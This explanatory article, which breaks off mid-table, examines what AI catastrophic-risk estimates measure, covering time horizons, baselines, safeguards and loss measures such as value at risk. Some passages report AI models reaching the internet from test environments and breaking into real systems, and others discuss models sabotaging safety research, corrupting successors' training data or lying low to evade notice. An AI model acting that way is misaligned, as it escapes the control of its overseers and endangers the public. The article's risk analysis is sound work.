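# What catastrophic-risk estimates for AI systems measure: time horizon, losses and excluded harms

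## What a catastrophic-risk estimate has to specify

A catastrophic-risk estimate for artificial intelligence (AI) is a judgement about how likely AI systems are to cause harm on a very large scale, or how much such harm to expect. AI companies publish these estimates for their models, survey researchers collect them from experts, and individual scientists post them on social media. They may be expressed as percentages or in words such as "low". The ideas come from engineering, where analysts have long estimated the risk of rare accidents in nuclear power plants and similar installations.

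Three recent estimates of AI risk look hard to reconcile. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated its current models' risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). (A misaligned model acts, roughly, in ways a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable.) In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%. The median expert in a forecasting survey put the chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 at 62%.

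Hubinger's wording matters because news reports have altered it. He posted on X after his colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned over the risks; Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* dates the post to Wednesday 9 September 2026. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him most fully: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and then "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), paraphrased this as a chance that AI "could kill humans", omitting "all", so that a handful of deaths would fit the description.

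The first two estimates do not conflict, and Hubinger holds both. His 10% covers any system that anyone builds during the decade, while his later description of the risk as low, reported by Financial Express in *'AI could kill all humans'*, covers only today's models. The article also notes that the 10% is his personal view, which Anthropic has not adopted. The 62% covers a wider range of outcomes, since a major harm can fall far short of extinction, and a period about fourteen years longer. If the survey's definition of major harm includes extinction, anyone who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 must give at least 10% to major harm by 2050. But someone who gives 62% to major harm by 2050 need not give even 10% to extinction by 2036.

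Each of these estimates has its own *target quantity*, which consists of the event or loss it estimates and the period and scope it covers.

### Risk as a set of triplets

Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, set out a definition that risk analysts still use in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). To ask about a risk, they proposed, is to ask three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. One set of answers makes a triplet ⟨*s*, *p*, *x*⟩, where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the resulting damage. The risk is the whole list:

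*R* = {⟨*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ⟩}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*.

For a hypothetical AI assistant in its first year on sale, a list limited to deliberate attacks on essential services might have two entries: an attack shuts down a hospital's computers (5%, 10 deaths), and an attack disables a regional power grid for weeks (1.2%, 400 deaths). Any single figure for "the risk" summarizes that list and loses information. Kaplan and Garrick objected for this reason to defining risk as probability times consequence. Under that definition, a certain loss of ten lives equals a 1% chance of losing a thousand, though few people would treat them alike.

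They also saw that the list is never complete, so they allowed for one more entry for scenarios nobody had thought of. In AI, that entry may be the largest. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) examines eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe and includes a separate term for harm from any other pathway, which it rates as low. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the support for that term unsatisfying because it amounts to Anthropic having tried to think of further pathways. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the eight a reasonable list of things that might go wrong but denies that ruling them out rules out the rest.

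Later definitions add to these three parts. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, adopts a standard definition of risk that covers events, consequences, likelihood and *sources*, the elements that give rise to the risk. An estimate for an AI system needs to state the source because the same power failure could start with this assistant, a competitor's assistant, or something other than AI.

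### The choices that fix a target quantity

An estimate first has to specify the *systems covered*, because "current models" is ambiguous. The August rating is based on an assessment of Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, as of 15 July 2026. According to the LessWrong post, Opus 5 was released after that date. A full description also includes how each system is used. Anthropic's own staff use Model 2 heavily but the public cannot use it, so it could cause harm in different ways from a product on sale.

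An estimate must also specify the *triggering event*. Chin splits a risk pathway into hazard, event and consequence. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capability, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. An estimate can apply to any of these stages, and the probability falls from one to the next, since many models with a dangerous capability will never be used in an attack. The estimator also has to decide which causes count: misuse by people, accidents, or actions that a model takes by itself. Anthropic's misalignment rating concerns a model that would "autonomously exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" an organisation's systems or decisions. Mowshowitz points out that this excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. A bug that a Claude model wrote in good faith would therefore not count,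 however many people it killed.

An estimate also has to specify what *causal link* it requires between the system and the harm. Suppose an attacker plans the power-grid attack with the invented assistant, but could have done the same with a competitor's product a week later. The deaths count if the attacker only has to have used the system, but not if the attack has to have been impossible without it. The link can also run through intermediate steps. Anthropic counts actions that raise the risk of later harm, such as altering the results of safety research, even though another system may do the eventual damage. Chin gives an example where the link runs through people, with automation causing mass unemployment and the unemployment causing political breakdown. An estimate that covers only first-order effects leaves out the breakdown.

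The *loss measure* is the unit and summary in which the estimate counts harm, and the *severity threshold* is the size of loss above which an event is a catastrophe. Hubinger gave the probability of one event, with the threshold set at the loss of everybody. The August report instead estimates an amount, "the expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from misaligned computations in the covered models. The report's "low" is therefore not comparable with Hubinger's 10%, because one is a quantity of harm and the other a probability. A clear definition also does not make a quantity measurable. Mowshowitz accepts that one could in principle add up the expected harm from every computation, but he does not know how anyone would do it.

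An estimate needs two periods, although most people state only one. The *exposure period* is the time during which the system runs and can set harm in motion. The *consequence period* is the time during which that harm still counts. Hubinger's "within the next decade" could mean that the last death occurs before September 2036, or that events by then have made the deaths unavoidable. If the deaths take years to follow, the second reading gives a higher probability. The August rating limits exposure to present models, but its consequence period is long because it includes ways those models could make future ones misaligned.

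Two further choices, the baseline and the treatment of safeguards, can change a figure several times over while the evidence stays the same.

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a system adds to what would exist without it. *Absolute risk* is the total, including what the system adds. Suppose that the yearly chance of a power-grid attack with more than 100 deaths is 1.0% without the invented assistant and 1.2% with it. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points and the absolute risk is 1.2%. A developer deciding whether to release the assistant has good reason to look at the marginal risk, since that is the part its decision changes. The company that runs the grid has to prepare for the absolute risk.

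Marginal risk can be misleading when several companies sell near-equivalent products. Suppose five companies offer assistants that are equally useful to an attacker, and the yearly chance of an attack is 1.0% if none of the assistants exists and 2.0% if at least one does. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, because the attacker would use one of the other four assistants, even though together the companies have doubled the risk. Anthropic addresses this in its risk reports by defining "absolute risk" as the risk if all developers had similar models and practices, which in this example is 2.0%. However, that figure would not change if one company withdrew its product. Mowshowitz was glad that the August report included both marginal and absolute risk, and neither measure seems able to replace the other.

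An estimate also has to specify whether it assumes that *safeguards* work, fail, or work some of the time. Suppose the assistant's filters and monitoring stop three in four of the attacks it would otherwise make possible. The 0.2 points are then *residual risk*, the risk left after safeguards. Without safeguards the assistant would add 0.8 points, and with perfect ones it would add nothing. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the report's definitions, Anthropic's word "unmitigated" refers to harm that safeguards have not prevented. That makes the August rating a residual one, although the word is easy to misread as meaning that no safeguards are in place.

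The assumption about safeguards also has to match how people run the system. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and broke into real computer systems. According to Eastern Eye, the company said it had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards for testing. An estimate for the same models with safeguards switched on would not have covered those runs.

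### Catastrophic and existential, one system and all of AI

Writers on AI use "catastrophic" and "existential" together. Anthropic, for example, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. The two words mark different thresholds, and authors draw the line between them differently. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risks are the subset of catastrophic risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and still allow eventual recovery. They use "existential" for risks from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

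Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance to a huge but recoverable disaster and a 1% chance to an unrecoverable one, and treats the two as mutually exclusive. The catastrophic risk is then 4% under Chin's definition, which counts both, and 3% under Grey and Segerie's, which counts only the recoverable one. Chin's threshold is also much lower, at several million people, while Grey and Segerie's is 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million. Grey and Segerie's threshold refers to people affected. They cite the 1918 influenza pandemic as a historical example, but its 50 to 100 million deaths were about 3% to 6% of the people then alive, so it passes 10% only if the sick are counted as well as the dead.

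An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Grey and Segerie count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as one, along with a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Hubinger's statement covers neither, so the reader cannot tell from his 10% what probability he would give to existential catastrophe as a whole.

"P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity. It has no agreed definition. Some people mean extinction, others include any permanent loss of control over the future, and many don't specify a date. Their estimates cover AI as a whole, including systems that do not exist yet and the reactions of governments and competitors. Because most of the risk may come from later models, p(doom) can be high even when the risk from a model deployed today is low.

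Adding up the risks from each AI system can overstate the risk from AI as a whole, because the same harm can be attributed to two systems. If one model corrupts its successor's training data and the successor then causes a disaster, a careful assessor could attribute the deaths to either model, and adding the two assessments would count those deaths twice.

### A form for stating an estimate

The form below sets out every choice for the invented assistant. Anyone who disputes the 0.2 can see which line to dispute.

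| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | The assistant, version 4, as its developer sells it; no copies that others have modified |
| Triggering event | A deliberate attack on a power grid; accidents and the assistant's own unprompted actions do not count |
| Causal link | The attack would not have taken place, or would have failed, without the assistant |
| Loss measure and severity threshold | Probability of at least one attack that kills more than 100 people |
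| Exposure period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Consequence period | Deaths within 12 months of the attack |
| Baseline | Marginal, against a world in which all other AI systems on sale on 1 January 2027 remain available |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitoring stop three in four of the attacks that the assistant would otherwise make possible |
| Estimate | 0.2 percentage points (1.2% with the assistant, 1.0% without it) |

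## How the time horizon changes the estimate

The form for the invented assistant lists the exposure period and the consequence period on separate lines. Lengthening either one usually raises the estimate, because a longer exposure period gives the assistant more opportunities to start something harmful, and a longer consequence period allows more time for damage from whatever it has started.

### Exposure and consequence periods

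Suppose programmers at an electricity company use the assistant for six months and then switch to another product. There is a 0.3% chance that the assistant has left a serious flaw in the software that controls the grid. Such a flaw would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year after the switch. Over the first year, the risk is 0.3% × 10% = 0.03%. Over ten years, the flaw would have a 65% chance of causing a disaster, so the risk is about 0.2%. The exposure period is six months in both cases, but the one-year estimate leaves out most of the risk those six months created.

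The exposure period may begin before a model goes on sale. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, which Anthropic's staff used before the public did. The company expects a substantial part of the risk from sabotage (tampering by the model) to come from this internal use, because models get powerful permissions there first. An exposure period that starts on the release date would leave out the internal use before release. Exposure can also continue after the company withdraws the model, since anyone who has stolen a copy can keep running it.

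There is usually a point between the first harmful act and the last death after which nobody can prevent the outcome. Anthropic's February report puts that point at least a few days after the start for most pathways to catastrophe, which would give staff time to step in. The August edition assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. But staff can step in only if they notice the harmful act. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one of Anthropic's evaluations, and that the company found out only through a retrospective review it began after events at OpenAI.

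### From a yearly rate to a longer period

If the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *T* such years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*T*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

With *p* at 0.5%, this gives:

| Period | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Simple multiplication (0.5% × years) |
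|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| One year | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ten years | 4.9% | 5% |
| 25 years | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| 100 years | 39.4% | 50% |

Multiplying the yearly probability by the number of years is good enough for short periods and small probabilities. Over longer periods it gives too high a figure, because it counts a future with two catastrophes twice. The larger practical danger is that two people with the same yearly rate in mind appear to disagree by a factor of almost 50 because one quotes the six-month figure and the other the 25-year figure.

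The formula applies only if *p* is the same every year. If *p* changes, the chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_*T*). For example, if the annual chance starts at 0.5%, the five-year chance is about 2.5% if the rate stays constant, 14.7% if it doubles every year, and just under 1% if it halves every year.

Anthropic's own ratings suggest that the rate has been rising. In February the company called the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the rating was "low", and Axios reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The three ratings differ slightly in scope, so the trend is only approximate. In the April update Anthropic described Mythos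 Preview as much more capable than any earlier model and said that people let it work with less supervision. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged these errors tolerable for a model at that level of capability but not for more capable ones, so the same safeguards could leave a higher risk a year later, with more capable models.

Safeguards also change. Between its 2025 pilot report and February 2026, Anthropic replaced the models that check its staff's Claude sessions for bad behaviour with more effective ones, which should have lowered the rate. Other safeguards had gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a gap in those filters lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. A yearly figure that assumes working filters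 does not apply to the chats in which they were off.

Even a calendar year may be a poor unit for a time horizon, because the pace of AI development can change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, mostly because AI models were helping. If they are right, a year now brings about as much progress as two years did before. Outsiders cannot easily check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

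Converting a long-term estimate into a yearly one is just as uncertain. If Hubinger's figure for the next decade is exactly 10%, a constant yearly risk would be 1.05%. If the yearly risk instead doubled every year, the same 10% total would mean a risk of about 0.01% in the first year and about 5% in the tenth. Readers therefore can't work out from his figure how dangerous he thinks the next six months are.

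The formula also fails when the rate is constant but unknown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a certain type of system is dangerous, with a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, and a 95% chance that it is harmless. The risk in the first year is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, the same as in the table. But over 25 years a dangerous system has a 93% chance of causing a catastrophe and a harmless one has none, so the overall risk is 4.6%, not the 11.8% that the formula gives. Each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the system is harmless, so the annual risk falls below 0.5% after the first year.

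A longer horizon can raise absolute risk without raising marginal risk. Suppose the assistant makes a new kind of attack possible one year before a competitor's product would have, and that the attack then has a 1% chance of happening each year. In the first year, the marginal and absolute risk are both 1%. Over ten years, the absolute risk grows to 9.56%. Without the assistant, the attack would have been possible for only nine of those years, with a risk of 8.65%, so the marginal risk is 0.91 percentage points, slightly less than after one year.

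### Successive models

Developers replace their models every few months, so the long-run risk from a company is the accumulated risk from a series of models. Suppose ten models each have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe over their whole time in use. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%.

A reader of ten separate reports would see 0.2% in each and might never see the combined 2%. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, that Anthropic has committed to a risk report every three to six months. If each report covered one new model, the ten would take two and a half to five years to appear.

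The risks from one company's models are unlikely to be independent, because the models come from similar training methods and the same people monitor them. If ten models each had a 0.2% risk of causing a catastrophe and those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2%. In an extreme case, all the risk comes from one hidden fault in the training process, which has a 0.2% chance of existing and would make all ten models cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then only 0.2%. If half of each model's risk comes from the shared fault and half from separate causes, the chance is about 1.1%.

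When the figure for each model stays fixed, a shared cause lowers the probability that any catastrophe occurs. The expected number of catastrophes is still 0.02 in all three cases, but they happen together instead of separately, and a society that could recover from one might not recover from ten. Extinction can happen only once, so the lower probability is the relevant figure for it.

Estimates for individual models may also all be wrong in the same direction if they rely on the same evidence. In the April update, Anthropic reasoned that earlier models had shown no warning signs of dangerous goals after release, so its development process probably tends to produce models without them. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been over their predecessors. If the argument is wrong, the error affects every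 model the company applied it to. If ten models were each rated at 0.2% but had a true risk of 2%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%, assuming the risks were otherwise independent.

The missing bioweapon filters may be an example. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during those eleven months, and its February report listed real-time filters among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. If the gap affected both models, any estimate that assumed complete filtering was too low for both.

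### Harm through later systems

A model can also cause harm by making a later one more dangerous. The February report describes eight pathways from sabotage to catastrophe. Each creates the conditions for a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting the next model's training data, rather than causing mass casualties directly.

Anthropic measures this harm by how much it raises the later risk. One example, from a footnote in the February report, is a 50% or greater proportional increase in the likelihood of a "transformative global catastrophe". According to another footnote, such an increase implies an expected harm about half as large as that of the later risks. This is because a catastrophe with probability *b* and loss *L* has an expected loss of *b* × *L*, so raising *b* by half adds 0.5 × *b* × *L*.

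This is the harm if the model does raise the later risk. To get the risk from the model today, one has to multiply by the chance that it will. Suppose the later risk is 4% and there is a 1% chance that today's model raises it by half, to 6%. The model then adds

1% × (6% − 4%) = 0.02 percentage points,

or one chance in 5,000. The total later risk is 4.02%.

The result depends as much on the baseline level of later risk as on the model. The same model adds 0.002 percentage points if the baseline is 0.4% and 0.05 if it is 10%. Two assessors could agree on how the model behaves and how well the monitoring works, but still produce estimates that differ 25-fold because one is more pessimistic about AI in general. An assessment that expresses harm as a proportional increase should therefore state the baseline, and the footnotes in the February report do not.

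The estimate also depends on which event it counts. The chance that the model tampers successfully is 1%, and the chance that it tampers and a catastrophe follows is 1% × 6% = 0.06%. Two-thirds of those catastrophes would have happened anyway, so the tampering adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk. Anthropic's February rating is for catastrophic outcomes that Opus 4.6's misaligned actions "substantially enabled", which could refer to either the 0.06% or the 0.02 points.

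The April update kept the 50% example but changed what it applied to. In February, Anthropic applied it to later catastrophes that could follow from automated research, including harm that AI systems initiate and upheavals in the balance of power when people control the technology. In April, it covered increases in "major harms initiated by future more powerful AI systems". The April wording probably excludes a case that the February wording covers, in which a model's sabotage helps a small group of people seize power years later.

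Double counting makes only a small difference in this example. If one assessor attributes 0.02 percentage points to today's model and another later attributes the full 4.02% to its successor, the sum is 4.04%, although the chance of a catastrophe is 4.02%. Both assessments can still be right for their own purpose, because stopping today's model would remove 0.02 points and stopping the successor would remove all 4.02. Adding them counts the 0.02 points twice, so to calculate a total for the company, an assessor has to assign each catastrophe to one model or estimate the chance of catastrophe for the whole series at once.

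The opposite mistake is to leave the harm out of both reports, which happens if the first assessor counts only damage that today's model does directly and the second assumes that the successor's training data are clean.

### Arguments for short and long horizons

The main argument for a short horizon is that assessors can test existing models and examine records of their use, which they cannot do for future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accordingly limits its verdict to Anthropic's models as of 15 July. It agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A short horizon also suits release decisions. A company deciding this month whether to release a model needs to know what risk that model would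 add, and it can decide about the next one later.

Short-term estimates are also easier to check. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's claims about automated research and found the evidence inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field since its release. But that evidence became available only after Anthropic had taken the risk. A few months without incident are also weak evidence about harm that takes years to appear. In its April update, Anthropic conceded that a misaligned model could in principle avoid doing anything noticeable for many months after release, though it thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

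A short-term estimate also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic published its August report a month after the date it covers, a lag that Mowshowitz thinks would have seemed fine a year earlier. The outside reviews came later. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, and the review of automated research followed on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date its verdict applies to.

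How much risk a six-month estimate leaves out depends on when one expects the danger. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people in six months. On that view, a six-month estimate covers much of the risk. The magazine reports that most people in the field who worry about such disasters think they are more likely to be a few years away. On their view, the estimate misses most of the risk.

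The case for a long horizon is strongest for harm that is delayed or irreversible. If a model corrupts its successors, the damage may appear only after the company has retired it, and an estimate that stops at retirement gives the developer no reason to prevent it. Mowshowitz also wants risk reports to project the risk from future models and say whether the company is on course to handle it. But a long forecast depends on choices that other people, including later developers and governments, have yet to make. For a decision about one model, a short exposure period with a long consequence period seems best. The assessor then has to judge only what this model may cause, and delayed harm still counts.

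When the consequence period is long, analysts have to decide whether a death far in the future should count as much as one now. Analysts who *discount* divide a loss *t* years away by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 3% a year, a death in 25 years counts as 0.48 of a death today, and a death in 100 years as 0.05. At 1%, the figures are 0.78 and 0.37.

Discounting money makes sense because money invested today can buy more later, but that reason does not apply to lives. An assessor can discount future deaths for the chance that something else will kill those people first, but this counts the chance twice if the estimate's probabilities already include it. The remaining justification is that later deaths matter less simply because they are later, which people alive in 2100 will have little reason to accept. The practical argument for some discount is that without one,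 remote and speculative harms can outweigh everything an assessor can measure.

The consequence period and discount rate matter most for extinction, because it would also prevent future generations from existing. Extinction today would kill about 8 billion people. Suppose that 100 million people would otherwise have been born each year for the next thousand years. Counting them adds 100 billion lives without a discount, about 10 billion with a discount of 1% a year, and about 3.3 billion at 3%. Someone who thinks that people who are never born lose nothing would count only the 8 billion, however long the consequence period. These choices make almost no difference for a power failure that kills 400 people and from which the region recovers.

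## How the loss measure changes the estimate

Two assessors can agree on the systems, scenarios and period but disagree about which system is the most dangerous, because they summarize losses differently. One adds up expected deaths, while the other estimates the probability that a single accident kills 50 people or more.

Many published figures about AI do not measure losses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do. A score on a test of hacking skill, for example, is an input to a risk estimate, but the estimate itself has to be expressed in terms of harm and likelihood.

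Three invented systems make the differences between loss measures easy to see:

- System A has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people.
- System B has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills a million people.
- System C kills one person every year, each in a separate incident.

### Expected loss and exceedance

The *expected loss* is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up:

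E[*X*] = Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *X* is the number of deaths in a year. For A this is 1% × 100 = 1 death a year, for B it is one millionth of a million, which is also 1, and for C it is simply 1. By this measure the three systems are equally bad. The figure is an average over a great many years, and for A and B no actual year comes close to it, since A kills either nobody or 100 people.

The *exceedance probability* is the chance that losses are larger than a stated size, P(*X* > *x*). The yearly chance of an event with at least 50 deaths (*X* > 49) is 1% for A, 0.0001% for B and zero for C, so A is 10,000 times worse than B by this measure. At a threshold of 1,000 deaths, only B has any risk. The choice of threshold therefore determines which system ranks as the worst.

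A threshold also excludes events that fall just below it. If A's accident killed 49 people and happened twice as often, A would cause almost as many expected deaths as before (0.98 a year), but its chance of an event with at least 50 deaths would fall from 1% to zero.

An *exceedance curve* avoids the choice of threshold by giving the exceedance probability for every size of loss. It can be built from Kaplan and Garrick's list of triplets by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst. Safety engineers use a version called the *F-N curve*, which plots *F*(*N*), the yearly frequency of events that kill *N* or more people, against *N*. A frequency can be greater than 1, as when a factory has three accidents a year, but for rare events it is practically the same as a probability.

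A's curve is flat at 1% up to 100 deaths and then drops to zero. B's is flat at one in a million up to a million deaths, and C's starts at one a year and ends after a single death. Adding up *F*(*N*) for every *N* from 1 upwards gives the expected deaths, which for A is 100 × 1% = 1. This sum is the area under the curve. It is the same for all three, so they have the same expected loss despite their different shapes.

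The estimate also depends on whether a threshold applies to one event or to a whole year. If a thousand customers each ran a copy of C, 1,000 people would die every year, but no event would kill more than one. The chance of at least 1,000 deaths would then be 100% in a year and zero in any single event. With software, the estimate can also depend on what counts as one event. If a single flaw in an AI medical assistant causes 60 fatal overdoses in 60 hospitals, one assessor may record one event and another may record 60.

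### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often start from the other end and ask how large a loss they should prepare for. *Value at risk*, which the bank J.P. Morgan introduced in the 1990s, starts from a small probability *q* and gives the smallest loss that has at most that chance of being too low:

VaR_*q* = the smallest *x* for which P(*X* > *x*) ≤ *q*.

With *q* at 0.5%, or one year in 200, the value at risk is 100 deaths for A, 1 for C and 0 for B. B looks the safest even though it could kill a million people, because its accident is rarer than one year in 200 and the measure leaves out losses that rare.

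*Expected shortfall* is the average loss over the worst share *q* of outcomes:

ES_*q* = (1/*q*) ∫₀^*q* VaR_*u* d*u*.

For a system with one possible accident of size *M* and probability *p*, expected shortfall is *M* × min(*p*/*q*, 1), a formula that *Coherent risk from finite models* (2026) uses for a simple catastrophe. With *q* at 0.5% again, A's expected shortfall is 100 deaths, because A has its accident in all of the worst 0.5% of years. B has its accident in only one in 5,000 of those years, so its expected shortfall is a million deaths divided by 5,000, or 200. B is now the worst of the three. With *q* at 1% or more, however, A and B have the same expected shortfall.

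| Measure | A | B | C | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Chance of at least 1 death | 1% | 0.0001% | 100% | C |
| Chance of at least 50 deaths in one event | 1% | 0.0001% | 0 | A |
| Chance of at least 1,000 deaths in one event | 0 | 0.0001% | 0 | B |
| Value at risk, *q* = 0.5% | 100 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Expected shortfall, *q* = 0.5% | 100 | 200 | 1 | B |
| Largest possible loss in a year | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 | B |

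Value at risk has another flaw, which matters for a company with several models. *Improved Estimator of the Conditional Tail Expectation* (2020) explains that it is not *subadditive*, which means the value at risk of two combined risks can be larger than the sum of their separate values. Take two independent systems, each with a 0.4% yearly chance of killing 100 people. With *q* at 0.5%, each has a value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one of them causes an accident is about 0.8%, so the pair has a value at risk of 100 deaths. A company that reported on its systems one at a time could truthfully report zero for each. Expected shortfall avoids this problem, which is why many authors prefer it. In this example, it is 80 deaths for each system and about 100 for the pair.

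### Heavy tails

A, B and C each have only one possible size of accident. Real losses vary in size, and a few very large ones can make up most of the total. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) describes this as usual in insurance and cites a 1998 ice storm in eastern Canada that led to more than 840,000 claims.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if large losses become rarer only slowly as their size increases. The standard model is a power law, also called a Pareto distribution:

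P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*k* for *x* ≥ *m*,

where *m* is the smallest loss and *k* is the tail index. A lower *k* means a heavier tail. If *k* is 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only five times less likely. Losses between 1,000 and 10,000 therefore add about twice as much to the expected loss as losses between 100 and 1,000, losses between 10,000 and 100,000 add twice as much again, and so on without end. The expected loss is infinite, as it is whenever *k* is 1 or less.

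Analysts have found such values in real data. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists published estimates of *k*: about 0.7 for some wind damage, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Some models of deaths in pandemics and major earthquakes also have an infinite mean, according to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024).

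An accident can't kill more people than are alive, so an analyst can cap the distribution of deaths at a maximum. The expected loss then depends on that maximum. Suppose a type of accident has a *k* of 0.7 and the smallest accident kills one person. Half of these accidents kill fewer than three people. The average is about 208 deaths per accident if the maximum is a million, and about 3,100 if it is 8 billion. The entire 15-fold difference comes from the one accident in about 16,000 that would exceed a million deaths.

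When tails are heavy, exceedance probabilities are often safer to report than expected losses because they don't depend on the size of the worst case. For example, the chance of more than 1,000 deaths is the same whether the worst case is a million deaths or 8 billion. Expected shortfall lacks this advantage because it is infinite whenever the expected loss is infinite.

Nobody has enough data to estimate *k* for AI accidents. Insurers commonly model total losses as a random number of events, each with a random size. That requires a distribution of sizes, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can specify one without some idea of what could go wrong. It argues that many of the harms the most capable AI systems could cause have never happened and that nobody has thought of them.

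A small sample usually makes a heavy-tailed risk look too low. In 100 accidents of the imagined type, with a maximum of 8 billion deaths, the average will be below the true 3,100 more than 98% of the time. The average would normally reach 3,100 only if the sample included an accident with about 300,000 deaths. Estimates for systems A and B have the same problem in a simpler form. The probability of ten years without an accident is 90% for A and 99.999% for B, so an accident-free decade is hardly evidence for one over the other, and an analyst who used only the record would estimate zero deaths for both.

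*Coherent risk from finite models* calculates the size of such errors for a catastrophe with a 0.5% probability. The true expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes is 20% of the catastrophe's size. With 32 independent observations, there is an 85% chance of seeing no catastrophe, which gives an estimate of zero. If there is at least one, the estimate is the catastrophe's full size, five times the true value. With 512 observations, the estimate is about right on average, but the typical error is still 12.5% of the catastrophe's size, more than half the true value.

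*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) explains that testing an AI system at random runs into the same difficulty. The formula for years without a catastrophe also applies to tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, a developer needs about three million tests. Estimating the expected loss is harder still. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, to find a number of tests that is always sufficient. This number grows with the square of the largest possible loss. For 95% confidence that the estimate of expected deaths is within half a death of the true value, the inequality gives about 74,000 tests if the worst case is 100 deaths and more than seven trillion if it is a million. The paper therefore recommends searching deliberately for failures.

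### Deaths and dollars

In 2005 an explosion and fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England injured more than 40 people and killed nobody. The official inquiry put the economic impact at £1 billion, according to the Health and Safety Executive, Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. An assessment that counted only deaths would record no loss from the explosion and fire.

Several AI laws, company policies and surveys set two thresholds, one in dollars and one in deaths, and count an event that reaches either. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold gives an amount in dollars per death. The table applies three such pairs of thresholds to two hypothetical events: a power grid attack that kills 40 people and costs $5 billion, and a disease outbreak that kills 200,000 and costs $50 billion.

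| Thresholds | Dollars per death | Grid attack | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
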